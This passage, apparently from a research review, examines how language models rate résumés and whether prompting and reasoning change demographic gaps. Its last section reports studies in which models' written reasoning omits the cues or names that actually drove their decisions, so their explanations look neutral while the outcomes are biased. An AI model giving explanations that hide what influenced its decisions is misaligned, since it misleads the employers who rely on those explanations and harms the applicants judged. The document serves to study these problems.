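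For example, suppose the students give 100 résumés a 3 for education, and that GPT-4 has an 80% chance of giving each one a 3 and a 20% chance of giving it a 1. In the first run, about 20 résumés receive a 1, and a researcher selects those 20 because GPT-4's ratings are two points below the students'. If GPT-4 rates them again with the same prompt, about 16 will receive a 3, so agreement on the selected résumés will rise from 0% to about 80%.

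According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a review of the problem in medical research, the effect is more noticeable when measurements contain more error and when researchers remeasure only a subsample selected based on the first measurement. The 198 résumés are a subsample of this kind.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, showed that raters can appear to conform to a group's ratings they have never seen. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces, then rated them again half an hour later. After each first rating, a computer generated a "group rating" that was often higher or lower than the student's own, but the students never saw it. Their second ratings still appeared to move towards the group's when analysed in the usual way. The computer had tended to place the group rating below high first ratings and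 above low ones, so a drift back towards the average looked like conformity. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings.

The same thing happens when researchers compare language models. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of Meta's Llama model 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. The newer version tended to do better on questions the older version usually got wrong and worse on those the older version usually got right, which Cacioli attributes partly to regression. A comparison based on one answer per question from each version flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over the repeated runs.

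Vaishampayan and colleagues don't report running the zero-shot prompt again on the same 198 résumés, which would have shown how much the ratings vary by chance. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) used this kind of baseline in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, where two GPT-6 models scored 572 unaltered CVs seven times. The scores were very stable, with an intraclass correlation (agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect) of 0.94 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.99 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But a single run's top five left out, on average, 30% of the candidates with the best average scores for Luna and 18% for Sol. Without the repeated runs, a researcher who changed the prompt could have mistaken this turnover for an effect of the new wording.

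Rerunning the original prompt would solve only part of the problem. Every prompt leads to some consistent mistakes of its own, and the researchers selected résumés on which the zero-shot prompt had done badly. A different prompt that was no better overall might do well on these résumés and badly on others. The researchers could not see whether the new prompts made previously fine ratings worse, because they did not try them on the remaining 538 résumés. They needed to test every prompt on all 736 résumés or on a random sample.

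The selection also makes the zero-shot prompt look worse than it was. On work experience, its ratings correlated with the students' at 0.57 across all 736 résumés but at only 0.11 among the selected 198. The best new prompt reached only 0.36 on this criterion. An employer should therefore not expect the improvement in the table to carry over to an ordinary set of applications.

The small gain of the chain-of-thought prompt over the structured prompt is more trustworthy than the large gain over the zero-shot prompt, at least for difficult résumés like these. The structured and chain-of-thought results both came from new attempts at the same résumés, so both benefited from regression to the mean.

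### Why luck cannot easily explain the certifications result

Exact matches on certifications rose from 34 to 108 when the researchers introduced the structured prompt. Chance alone could explain this only if rerunning GPT-4 turned at least 74 of the 164 mismatches (45%) into exact matches. Its ratings would have to vary a great deal from run to run, but the researchers had judged them consistent in their earlier trial on other résumés.

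One kind of disagreement also gives reason to expect a real improvement. When an applicant had no certifications and needed none, GPT-4 gave a 1 and the students gave a 3 because they followed different rules, so running the same prompt again would mostly have produced another 1. The structured prompt supplied scoring criteria, and the researchers report that the new prompts reduced disagreements of this kind. Adopting the students' rule would move GPT-4's rating directly from 1 to 3, which would explain why so many mismatches became exact matches.

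The structured prompt added 40 matches on education but only five on skills, which is also evidence against luck as the main cause. Across all 736 résumés, the researchers found almost the same number of large disagreements on the two criteria, 161 for skills and 160 for education. If the selected résumés had a similar balance and GPT-4 was about equally erratic on both criteria, regression to the mean should have added a similar number of matches to each.

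The researchers say that the prompts helped most where the two raters had been using different scoring rules. This explanation fits the results for certifications and education, and also for work experience, where such differences were rare and the gain was small. It fits skills less well, because the raters had used different rules in 98 of the large disagreements on skills, yet the prompts brought hardly any gain. GPT-4 tended to be more lenient than the students on skills, and a general instruction may not settle how much evidence of a skill is enough. The researchers also found that even with the steps and the example, GPT-4 sometimes credited applicants with things their résumés did not mention.

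Studies of other models also suggest that much disagreement with human raters remains when a model repeats its ratings. In Sunkavalli's experiment, one or two ratings per essay were enough for good repeatability, but averaging more ratings from the same model did not improve accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo may have been less stable than those models, so some of the 74 extra matches on certifications probably came from regression.

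### Closer agreement can widen a group gap

Vaishampayan and colleagues do not report group gaps for any of the three new prompts. The 20 zero-shot gaps may not apply to these prompts, because a substantially different prompt can change how a model rates. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that a structurally rewritten prompt is effectively a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability check.

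Better agreement with human raters does not guarantee a smaller gap between groups. Suppose human raters give groups A and B average ratings of 3.0 and 3.8, while a model gives them 2.0 and 2.3. If a new prompt moves every model rating halfway towards the human one, the model's averages become 2.5 and 3.05, and its gap grows from 0.3 to 0.55.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
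| Model, old prompt | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Model, new prompt | 2.5 | 3.05 | 0.55 |

The model now agrees better with the humans about both groups, but its gap has nearly doubled. If *w* is the share of the distance that the ratings move, the new gap is

$$\text{new gap} = (1 - w) \times \text{model's old gap} + w \times \text{human gap}$$

With *w* = 0.5, this gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. A model that matches the humans perfectly has the same gap they do, including any part that comes from bias. The wider gap makes the model more accurate if group B is better qualified by 0.8 points, but if the two groups are equally qualified, the model reproduces the humans' bias. Agreement scores would be the same in both cases.

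A new scoring rule can also narrow the gap between two groups' average ratings. Suppose a job requires no certificates, and 60% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B have none. Applicants with a certificate get a 4. If applicants without one get a 1, group A averages 2.2 and group B averages 3.1, a gap of 0.9. Raising that 1 to a 3 brings the averages to 3.4 and 3.7, a gap of 0.3. The rule doesn't use group membership, but changing it narrows the gap because a smaller share of group A has certificates.

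In the 2025 study, the new prompts changed GPT-4's ratings most on certifications. On that measure, the students had a larger gap between Asian and White applicants than GPT-4 did, and a smaller gap between men and women. If both raters favoured the same groups, moving GPT-4's ratings closer to the students' could have widened its racial gap and narrowed its gender gap.

Calculating the gaps for the 198 résumés would have given only a rough answer. If the sample had the same racial mix as the full set, it contained about 31 Asian and 90 White applicants. The 95% confidence interval for a Cohen's d between them would then extend about 0.4 in each direction, which is more than the largest gap GPT-4 showed between these groups under the zero-shot prompt (0.33). Comparing prompts on the same résumés would be more precise, but the researchers chose them for their unusual ratings, so the gaps might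 not be typical of the applicant pool.

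## Group gaps with reasoning switched on and off

To find out whether reasoning changes a group gap, researchers have to compare the gap in ratings of the same résumés with and without reasoning. The 2025 study did not do this for any of its chain-of-thought prompts, but other researchers have done it for brief written rationales and built-in reasoning.

The earliest experiments used questions about stereotypes instead of résumés, and their results differed. *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (Shaikh et al., 2022) found that step-by-step prompting led models to give more stereotyped answers. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell et al., 2023) found that it could reduce bias when the prompt also told the model to avoid bias.

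Later work with questions of this kind has had equally mixed results. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, gave five open models four sets of questions about gender, with and without "Let's think step by step". A typical question might mention a man and a woman and ask which is the nurse, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is always that it cannot be determined. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, step-by-step prompting made this answer more common in ten and less common in eight, with no change in two. Llama 3 8B's share of correct answers rose from 43% to 76% on one set, while the share for QwQ, a model trained to reason, fell from 85% to 68% on another.

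These results are weak evidence about résumé ratings. A model can avoid bias on such a question by declining to choose, and reasoning may make it more likely to do so. When rating a résumé, however, it has to give a number, and a half-point shift for one group will not look wrong in any single reply.

### A short rationale in 18 models

Tan and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with their nameless Singapore résumés. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 100 neutral résumés and give each applicant small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that an added detail could raise or lower the score. Each neutral résumé had 40 variants, five for every combination of four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) and two genders, making 4,100 résumés including the neutral ones. One Chinese male variant lists Mandarin, a robotics club, volunteering at an electronics repair event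 and building custom PCs. Models could infer the intended ethnicity and gender from such details almost perfectly.

All 18 models judged the variants in two settings: head to head against the neutral résumé, and one at a time on a scale of 1 to 100. In each setting, the models were told under one prompt to give only the verdict or score, and under another to write an explanation of two or three sentences first.

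The researchers used two measures. Disparity is the difference between the best- and worst-treated of the eight groups:

$$\text{disparity} = \max_g R_g - \min_g R_g$$

Here $R_g$ is group *g*'s win rate in the head-to-head setting, or the rate at which it reaches the top score for a job in the scoring setting. Deviation from ideal is the distance between the average of the eight groups, $\bar{R}$, and the result for a model that ignored the added details, $R^*$:

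$$\text{deviation} = \frac{|\bar{R} - R^*|}{R^*}$$

The ideal is 0.5 in the head-to-head setting and 1 in the scoring setting. If the eight head-to-head win rates range from 0.57 to 0.64 and average 0.60, disparity is 0.64 − 0.57 = 0.07 and deviation is (0.60 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.20. Only disparity measures a gap between groups, because deviation is calculated from their average.

| Setting | Measure | Without rationale | With rationale | Models that improved | Models that got worse | *p* |
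|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head to head | Disparity | 0.065 | 0.072 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Head to head | Deviation | 0.201 | 0.222 | 6 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Scoring | Disparity | 0.063 | 0.072 | 8 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Scoring | Deviation | 0.702 | 0.759 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |

All four averages got worse with a rationale, but the individual models split almost evenly on disparity. The *p*-values come from a sign test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each model were equally likely to improve or get worse. None is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Adding a rationale to the prompt would have given an employer roughly an even chance of widening the gap, depending on the model.

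This makes a rationale an unreliable remedy, but it doesn't show whether rationales do harm. With 18 models, a sign test reaches significance only if at least 14 move in the same direction. If rationales widened the gap in two-thirds of all models, a sample of 18 would reach that threshold less than a quarter of the time. A test that also used the size of each model's change would be more sensitive.

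The changes in average disparity, 0.007 and 0.009, are also small compared with other influences on the measure. Even without bias, the best of eight groups will always be somewhat ahead of the worst. Each group's win rate is an average over 500 comparisons, so if single results were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.25, chance alone would produce a disparity of about 0.03. Small changes to the prompt's wording also affect the measure. In four smaller models, average disparity was 0.067 with the scoring prompt's instruction to "use the full range", 0.064 when Tan and colleagues removed it, and 0.061 when they replaced it with a sentence saying that identical candidates should receive identical scores.

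Rationales also lowered agreement among the models about which groups to favour. Kendall's W, which measures this agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 to 0.64 in the head-to-head setting and from 0.48 to 0.42 in the scoring setting. A wider gap combined with less agreement looks more like added variation than a stronger shared preference, which should have raised agreement. However, the researchers did not test whether the fall in agreement was significant.

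Added variation could also explain why the average scoring deviation rose even though as many models improved as got worse. Any small difference between the scores of near-identical résumés stops them from tying for the top, even if the difference is unrelated to group. The published intervals imply that the spread among the 18 models roughly halved, so the rise probably came from models that had been near the ideal.

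Résumés with Chinese and Caucasian details ranked highest and those with Malay and Indian details lowest, with or without a rationale. Chinese men came first most often, and Malay and Indian women tended to be near the bottom. To check whether this reflected judgments about skills, the researchers gave four models résumés that differed from the neutral résumé only in the languages listed, for jobs with no stated language requirement. The Chinese variant had the highest win rate in all four models, and the difference between the best- and worst-treated ethnicities ranged from 0.008 to 0.133.

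Some models may have reasoned even when the prompt did not ask for a rationale. The 18 models include Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini, which have built-in reasoning. If these models reasoned before answering in both conditions, the experiment measured only the effect of adding a visible explanation for them.

### Reasons from older models

An earlier experiment with names and pronouns also found no consistent benefit. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, report results from a 2024 thesis on seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three versions of Llama 2. They combined 120 real résumés with men's names, women's names, or neutral names followed by pronouns, and asked the models how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Before any change to the prompt, the models were on average 14% more likely to hire a woman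 than an otherwise identical man, but they mostly recommended lower pay for women.

Asking for a reason sometimes weakened the evidence of a gender difference and sometimes strengthened it. In hiring decisions with pronouns, the *p*-value for Llama 2 13B rose from about one in ten billion to 0.03, which is still modestly significant. Llama 2 7B went from no detectable difference (*p* = 1.0) to one very unlikely to be due to chance. These results don't show how the size of the gap changed, because Gerszberg and colleagues define bias as one minus the *p*-value. On that measure, a *p* of 0.03 counts as a bias of 0.97 and a *p* of one in ten billion as practically 1, although the gaps behind them may differ greatly in size.

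Asking for reasoning had a more consistent effect on how strict the models were. It lowered the likelihood of hiring by 15% in the experiment with gendered names and by 26% in the one with pronouns. When both prompts included a statement about diversity, the reductions were 40% and 34%. Because a callback gap depends on the cut-off, researchers need to check for a change in strictness before attributing a change in the gap to reasoning.

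### A real company's description and a rule for selective hiring

In Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reasoning at first appears to remove a large gap. The researchers took real résumés from the information technology category of a public collection and made four versions of each, with names and pronouns that signalled a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. The model acted as a screening agent and decided whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, and the figures below are averages over the four.

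When the prompt gave little context, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black and White candidates at rates within about one percentage point of each other. The researchers then added a description of the employer, Meta, including its office locations and text about company culture from its careers page. With direct yes/no answers, the models favoured Black candidates by 6.6 points (GPT-4o), 8.4 points (Gemini) and 8.9 points (Claude). The gap remained when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity, and it also appeared with a description of Palantir.

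Next, the researchers had the models reason before answering. They called this a chain of thought in the prompt but asked for only one or two sentences, so it is closer to rationale prompting. The racial gap fell to 3.9 points for GPT-4o, 0.1 for Gemini and 2.4 for Claude. Finally, they kept the reasoning and added a rule to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The gap rose to 4.6 points for GPT-4o, 7.4 for Gemini and 7.8 for Claude.

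Karvonen and Marks conclude that reasoning eliminated the bias and that the selective rule brought it back. This fairly describes Gemini's results but not GPT-4o's. With reasoning, GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates under all four anti-bias instructions. With 222 pairs of decisions per instruction, the paper's formula gives an error bar that excludes zero for an average gap of 3.9 points, unless about a third of the pairs received different decisions for the two names. GPT-4o's gap shrank by about 40% but probably did not disappear.

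The fall from 8.9 to 2.4 points compares Claude 4 Sonnet without reasoning to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with it, so it does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the selective rule because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under it. The caption of their main chart mentions the substitution only for that condition, but the appendix lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both conditions with reasoning.

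The conditions also used slightly different sets of résumés. Judging from the published percentages, the yes/no condition with Meta's description used 120 résumés and the reasoning conditions used 111, apparently because the researchers left out nine very long ones. This difference is unlikely to explain a large change, but it makes the comparison less exact.

Gaps between men and women followed a similar pattern. GPT-4o favoured women by about 6 points with yes/no answers, 4 with reasoning, and 8 with reasoning and the selective rule. For Gemini, the figures were about 3, 1 and 8.

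### Can leniency explain the change?

With reasoning, the models also became much more lenient. Gemini invited 49% of candidates when it answered yes or no and 87% when it reasoned first. GPT-4o went from 59% to 80%. The selective rule then cut the rates to 47% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-4o. A model that invites nearly everybody has little room for a callback gap, so the gap could have narrowed because the models invited more candidates.

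A rough calculation can separate the two explanations. Suppose that a model forms a bell-shaped score for each group and invites everyone above a cut-off. The two invitation rates then give the distance between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations:

$$d_{\text{implied}} = \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{Black}}) - \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{White}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of a bell curve into a position on it, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If only leniency changed, the implied *d* should stay the same while the callback gap changes. The table applies the formula to the average invitation rates.

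| Model | Condition | White candidates invited | Black candidates invited | Callback gap (points) | Implied *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes/no | 56% | 63% | 6.6 | 0.17 |
| | Reasoning | 78% | 82% | 3.9 | 0.14 |
| | Reasoning, top 10% only | 18% | 22% | 4.6 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes/no | 45% | 53% | 8.4 | 0.21 |
| | Reasoning | 87% | 87% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| | Reasoning, top 10% only | 43% | 51% | 7.4 | 0.18 |
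| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes/no | 63% | 72% | 8.9 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reasoning | 83% | 86% | 2.4 | 0.11 |
| | Reasoning, top 10% only | 58% | 66% | 7.8 | 0.20 |

For GPT-4o, the implied *d* hardly changes. If reasoning had only made the model more lenient, the callback gap would have fallen from 6.6 to about 4.7 points. The observed gap was 3.9 points, so leniency accounts for most of GPT-4o's apparent improvement.

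Greater leniency alone would have left Gemini with a gap of about 4.4 points, but the actual gap was 0.1. Either the short reasoning reduced Gemini's preference, or the name made a difference for few of the candidates near its new, lower cut-off. The gap returned under the selective rule, which fits both explanations.

Gemini's first and last conditions, one without reasoning and one with it, had similar invitation rates (49% and 47%) and similar gaps (8.4 and 7.4 points). Reasoning therefore made little difference when Gemini was about equally selective. The comparison isn't perfect, because only the prompt with reasoning contained the selective rule. Separating the effect of reasoning from that of the rule would require yes/no answers with the rule, which the published data for these three models do not include.

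How much the selective rule widened GPT-4o's gap also depends on the measure. In percentage points, the gap grew only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.6, but White candidates' invitation rate fell from 95% of Black candidates' rate to 79%.

Leniency does not explain why the gaps appeared. GPT-4o invited 75% of candidates when the prompt had little context and 80% when it had Meta's description and reasoning, but the gap was about 1 point in the first case and 3.9 points in the second. The company description evidently did more than move the cut-off. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, so even the fuller prompts gave the models less information than a normal vacancy would.

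### Built-in reasoning

Few researchers have switched built-in reasoning on and off for résumé ratings. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did so for two unnamed models as a small addition to a much larger audit. They asked each model to rate 480 applications (12 applicant profiles, each under 40 names) from 1 to 5. With reasoning off, the models rated applications with Black names 0.075 higher than those with White names (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.138). With reasoning on, the difference was 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.071 to 0.088). The paper gives no unit for these figures, but they are probably points on the five-point scale, like its other rating differences.

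As with GPT-4 and the students, the relevant test is of the difference between the two gaps, 0.066, not whether each interval includes zero. If the two estimates are independent, that difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. They are probably correlated, because the models rated the same applications both times, but the correlation would have to be about 0.6 for the difference to be significant. Vohra and Ravikiran describe the rerun as exploratory.

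The gap was also tiny to begin with. Ratings in the main audit had a standard deviation of about 1.3, so 0.075 points corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.06. The prompts were minimal and lacked the kind of company description or hiring target that produced large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. Even if reasoning removed this small difference, it might not remove a larger one.

Comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the four models that had reasoning off gives weaker evidence in the same direction, because Gemini differs from them in far more than its reasoning setting. Vohra and Ravikiran could not disable Gemini's reasoning, which averaged 327 tokens per request in the main audit. Gemini's Black–White difference was −0.01 standard deviations, while the other four models had differences between 0.03 and 0.07 in favour of Black names.

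Large gaps can persist with built-in reasoning on. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning in a condition with Meta's description and a milder selective rule. The model invited 39% of candidates overall, with rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates than for white and male candidates. Karvonen and Marks do not report the same condition with reasoning off, so the effect of reasoning on these gaps is unknown.

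### Tests on other tasks

Experiments outside hiring give more reason to expect different results from different models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran a word-association task 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. For example, the model receives a list of words about careers and families and pairs each with a man's or a woman's name. A score of 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means every pairing goes against it.

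Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning switched on. The OpenAI comparison used two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning (0.41) and o3 with it (0.13), so other differences between the models may have contributed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score hardly changed, from 0.52 to 0.49, and Llama 3.3 70B's hardly changed under a step-by-step prompt. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash's racial gap almost vanished with one or two sentences of reasoning. The effect of reasoning on a model in one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in another.

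The reductions were also specific to social stereotypes. Apsel and Jones repeated the experiment with neutral words that tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", and found no similar reduction. If reasoning weakened all learned associations, it should have weakened these too. The researchers suggest that reasoning interacts with the training that developers use to discourage offensive answers. This would explain the differences between companies' models. It would also mean that reasoning might be less effective at reducing preferences that this training does not target, such as a preference for applicants with certain hobbies.

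*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares instant and reasoning modes in five leading models on moral dilemmas. With reasoning on, three of the models became more consistent when the people in a dilemma belonged to different demographic groups, and none became less consistent. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per reply for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so differences between models may partly reflect how much reasoning each produced.

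*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) reports the least favourable result for reasoning. It uses pairs of cases that differ only in a demographic trait and counts a pair as biased if the model gives the two cases different answers. Switching reasoning on created roughly five new biased pairs for every one it resolved. In one example from Adult, a dataset of US census records, Qwen3-32B gave both cases the same answer without reasoning but different answers with it.

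Random variation could produce a five-to-one ratio of newly biased pairs to resolved ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 pairs, and 30 are biased without reasoning. If reasoning makes its answers more erratic, so that every pair has a 13% chance of receiving different answers, it will create about 126 biased pairs and resolve about 26. That is nearly five to one, even if the new differences favour each group equally often. Such inconsistency is still unfair to an individual applicant, because the outcome changes when only the demographic trait does. But a group gap exists only if the differences favour one group overall, which the count of biased pairs does not measure. Repeating each condition unchanged would show how many pairs differ by chance.

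The last table shows the group gaps with reasoning off and on, for experiments that report both. For Karvonen and Marks, positive values favour Black candidates, and the uncertainty column gives the range across the four anti-bias instructions. For the other experiments, that column gives 95% confidence intervals. The gaps are in different units, so only the two values within a row are comparable.

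| Experiment and model | Change | Gap before | Gap after | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, 18 models, head to head | Rationale of 2–3 sentences | 0.065 | 0.072 | 0.043 to 0.088 before, 0.052 to 0.094 after |
| Tan and colleagues, 18 models, scoring | Rationale of 2–3 sentences | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.048 to 0.079 before, 0.057 to 0.089 after |
| Karvonen and Marks, GPT-4o | Reasoning of 1–2 sentences | 6.6 points | 3.9 points | 1.3 to 9.6 before, 2.7 to 5.4 after |
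| Karvonen and Marks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning of 1–2 sentences | 8.4 points | 0.1 points | 5.4 to 11.3 before, −1.8 to 3.2 after |
| Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet before, Claude 3.5 Sonnet after | Reasoning of 1–2 sentences and a different model | 8.9 points | 2.4 points | 7.1 to 11.3 before, 0.5 to 4.1 after |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, two unnamed models | Built-in reasoning | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.012 to 0.138 before, −0.071 to 0.088 after |
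| Apsel and Jones, Claude Opus 4.1, word association | Built-in reasoning | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.54 to 0.64 before, 0.14 to 0.22 after |
| Apsel and Jones, Gemini 2.5 Flash, word association | Built-in reasoning | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 to 0.57 before, 0.45 to 0.54 after |

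## Whether written reasoning reveals bias

An employer who reads a model's written reasoning to check for bias may miss it, because a name can affect the decision in two ways, neither of which has to appear in the reasoning.

An applicant's name can affect a model's rating in two ways. It can change what the model writes about the résumé, which then changes the rating. It can also shift the rating directly, even when the model writes the same reasons whatever the name, because the model computes the rating from all the text before it, including the name.

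The accounts assistant had run a payroll but listed no payroll software. By the text route, a model might mention the payroll experience under one name and the missing software under another, then rate her 4 under the first name and 3 under the second. By the direct route, it would mention both facts under both names and still give those different ratings.

An applicant's name could affect a model's verdict through the written reasoning, directly, or both. If it acts only through the reasoning, the reasoning should differ systematically between names, and applicants with the same reasoning should get the same verdicts on average. A direct effect should make verdicts differ between names even when the reasoning is identical. When a model gives its rating before its reasons, as GPT-4 did in the 2025 study, only a direct effect is possible.

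An employer normally sees one reply per applicant. With the text route, everything in that reply may be true and relevant, because the bias lies in which true statements the model includes. To detect the bias, the employer would have to compare the reply with replies for the same résumé under another name. With the direct route, even that comparison would show only a different verdict, with nothing odd in the reasons.

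### Explanations that omit the cause

In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can omit what drove its answer. They added misleading cues to prompts and checked whether the models' step-by-step explanations mentioned them. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues included answers suggested by a supposed expert, and they systematically changed the models' answers without appearing in the explanations. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports a similar result from the same study, in which models often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the trait that had influenced them.

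Young ran a larger test on 12 open models trained to reason, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). An earlier test that Young summarises found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures depend partly on how the replies are classified, since three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same replies.

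A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgments of an influence in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Employers who see only a summary of the reasoning may therefore miss an influence mentioned in the full text.

Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that when models are asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, they sometimes answer "yes" to both and give a plausible argument each time.

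Written reasoning that omits a hint may still have affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can be faithful. For example, a hint may lead a model to recall certain facts, and those facts may then lead it to the answer. A reader would see the facts but not learn why the model recalled those and not others. If a name on a résumé influenced a rating in this way, a reader would not notice its influence.

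### Biased decisions with neutral reasons

Karvonen and Marks looked for mentions of race or gender in the justifications that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in conditions with significant group gaps. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any. However, justifications of one or two sentences have little room for anything beyond the main qualifications.

Their check of Claude 4 Sonnet is more informative because the model's built-in reasoning was much longer. They examined 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the demographic signal, in a condition where the model clearly favoured Black and female candidates. Again, neither race nor gender appeared in the reasoning as a factor.

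In one pair, the model accepted a candidate named Tamika Williams and rejected one named Todd Baker with the same résumé. Its written reasoning for both listed about 20 years of IT experience and an engineering degree as strengths, and the résumé's format and the candidate's government background as weaknesses. For Williams, the model wrote that the skills were transferable and made her "interview-worthy despite some format issues". For Baker, it wrote that the same weaknesses might keep him out of the top tier. It also criticised the résumé for omitting his location, which it had not mentioned for Williams.

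Either text would seem reasonable on its own. But some of the 63 reversals, perhaps including this one, may have been random, in which case there was no demographic influence to disclose. The evidence of bias is the direction of the reversals across many résumés, which readers can't see from a single explanation.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on the same collection of résumés. Five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, with gaps of about 3 to 5 points. The models rarely gave gender or race as a reason, where "rarely" means in at most 30% of the cases in which the decision changed. This is a looser standard than the complete absence that Karvonen and Marks report.

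An example from their loan experiment fits the text route well. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was inconsistent with his job and might indicate fraud. When it described him as African American, the model wrote that the same income was strong and approved the loan. Either response is defensible, and neither mentions race. Across the experiment, the model approved minority applicants 6 percentage points more often, but it cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed.

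Some models' written reasoning does mention demographics. In a university admissions task, 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's replies discussed applicants' race, against 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok's replies included guesses based on names, such as that an applicant named Shanice probably belonged to an underrepresented minority. Mentioning a factor does not prove that it influenced the decision. In the loan task, some of Grok's replies noted an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues cannot tell whether the guesses about race changed Grok's admissions decisions, because their method stops testing a factor once a model's replies cite it often.

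The models' reasoning was much more likely to mention factors that an employer might legitimately consider. In one test, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the job's city raised the acceptance rate by 20 points, and the reasoning always discussed location. An explanation can therefore be accurate about the largest influences on a decision and still omit the effect of a name.

Training a model to reason may not make it more likely to mention what influenced its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues mention earlier work in which reasoning models acknowledged planted cues 59% of the time and other models 7%. But they found no such advantage on loan applications when they compared QwQ-32B, which is trained to reason, with a standard model built on the same base. QwQ-32B cited 96 of the 99 factors that significantly affected its decisions, and the standard model cited 104 of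 107. Because each model left only three factors unmentioned, the comparison could miss a modest difference between the two kinds of training.

### Tracing the effect of a name

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of a name's effect passes through the written reasoning. They ran Karvonen and Marks's prompts for a mid-level IT job on Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose full reasoning is visible. After running each prompt 100 times, they chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied. The model recommended an interview 46% of the time on average.

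Each résumé had four versions, with names suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. The researchers generated 500 reasoning texts for every version, or 16,000 in all. They replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, then used software to group the sentences about each résumé by meaning. For example, one group might contain differently worded sentences saying that the candidate has managed teams.

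To measure what a sentence did to the decision, they had the model continue its reasoning from different points in the text:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text including the sentence}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text before it})$$

With only one continuation from each point, the result for a single sentence is very noisy, but averaging over a whole group gives a more stable estimate.

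This method avoids overstating a sentence's effect, as simple counting would. The model answered "no" in 99% of the texts containing "Therefore, the answer is no", but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

Some effects would be hard to guess from reading the reasoning. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 points. The sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance for four of the résumés, even though it sounds like an argument for rejection, perhaps because the model had already mentioned seniority as a problem and the "maybe" softened it.

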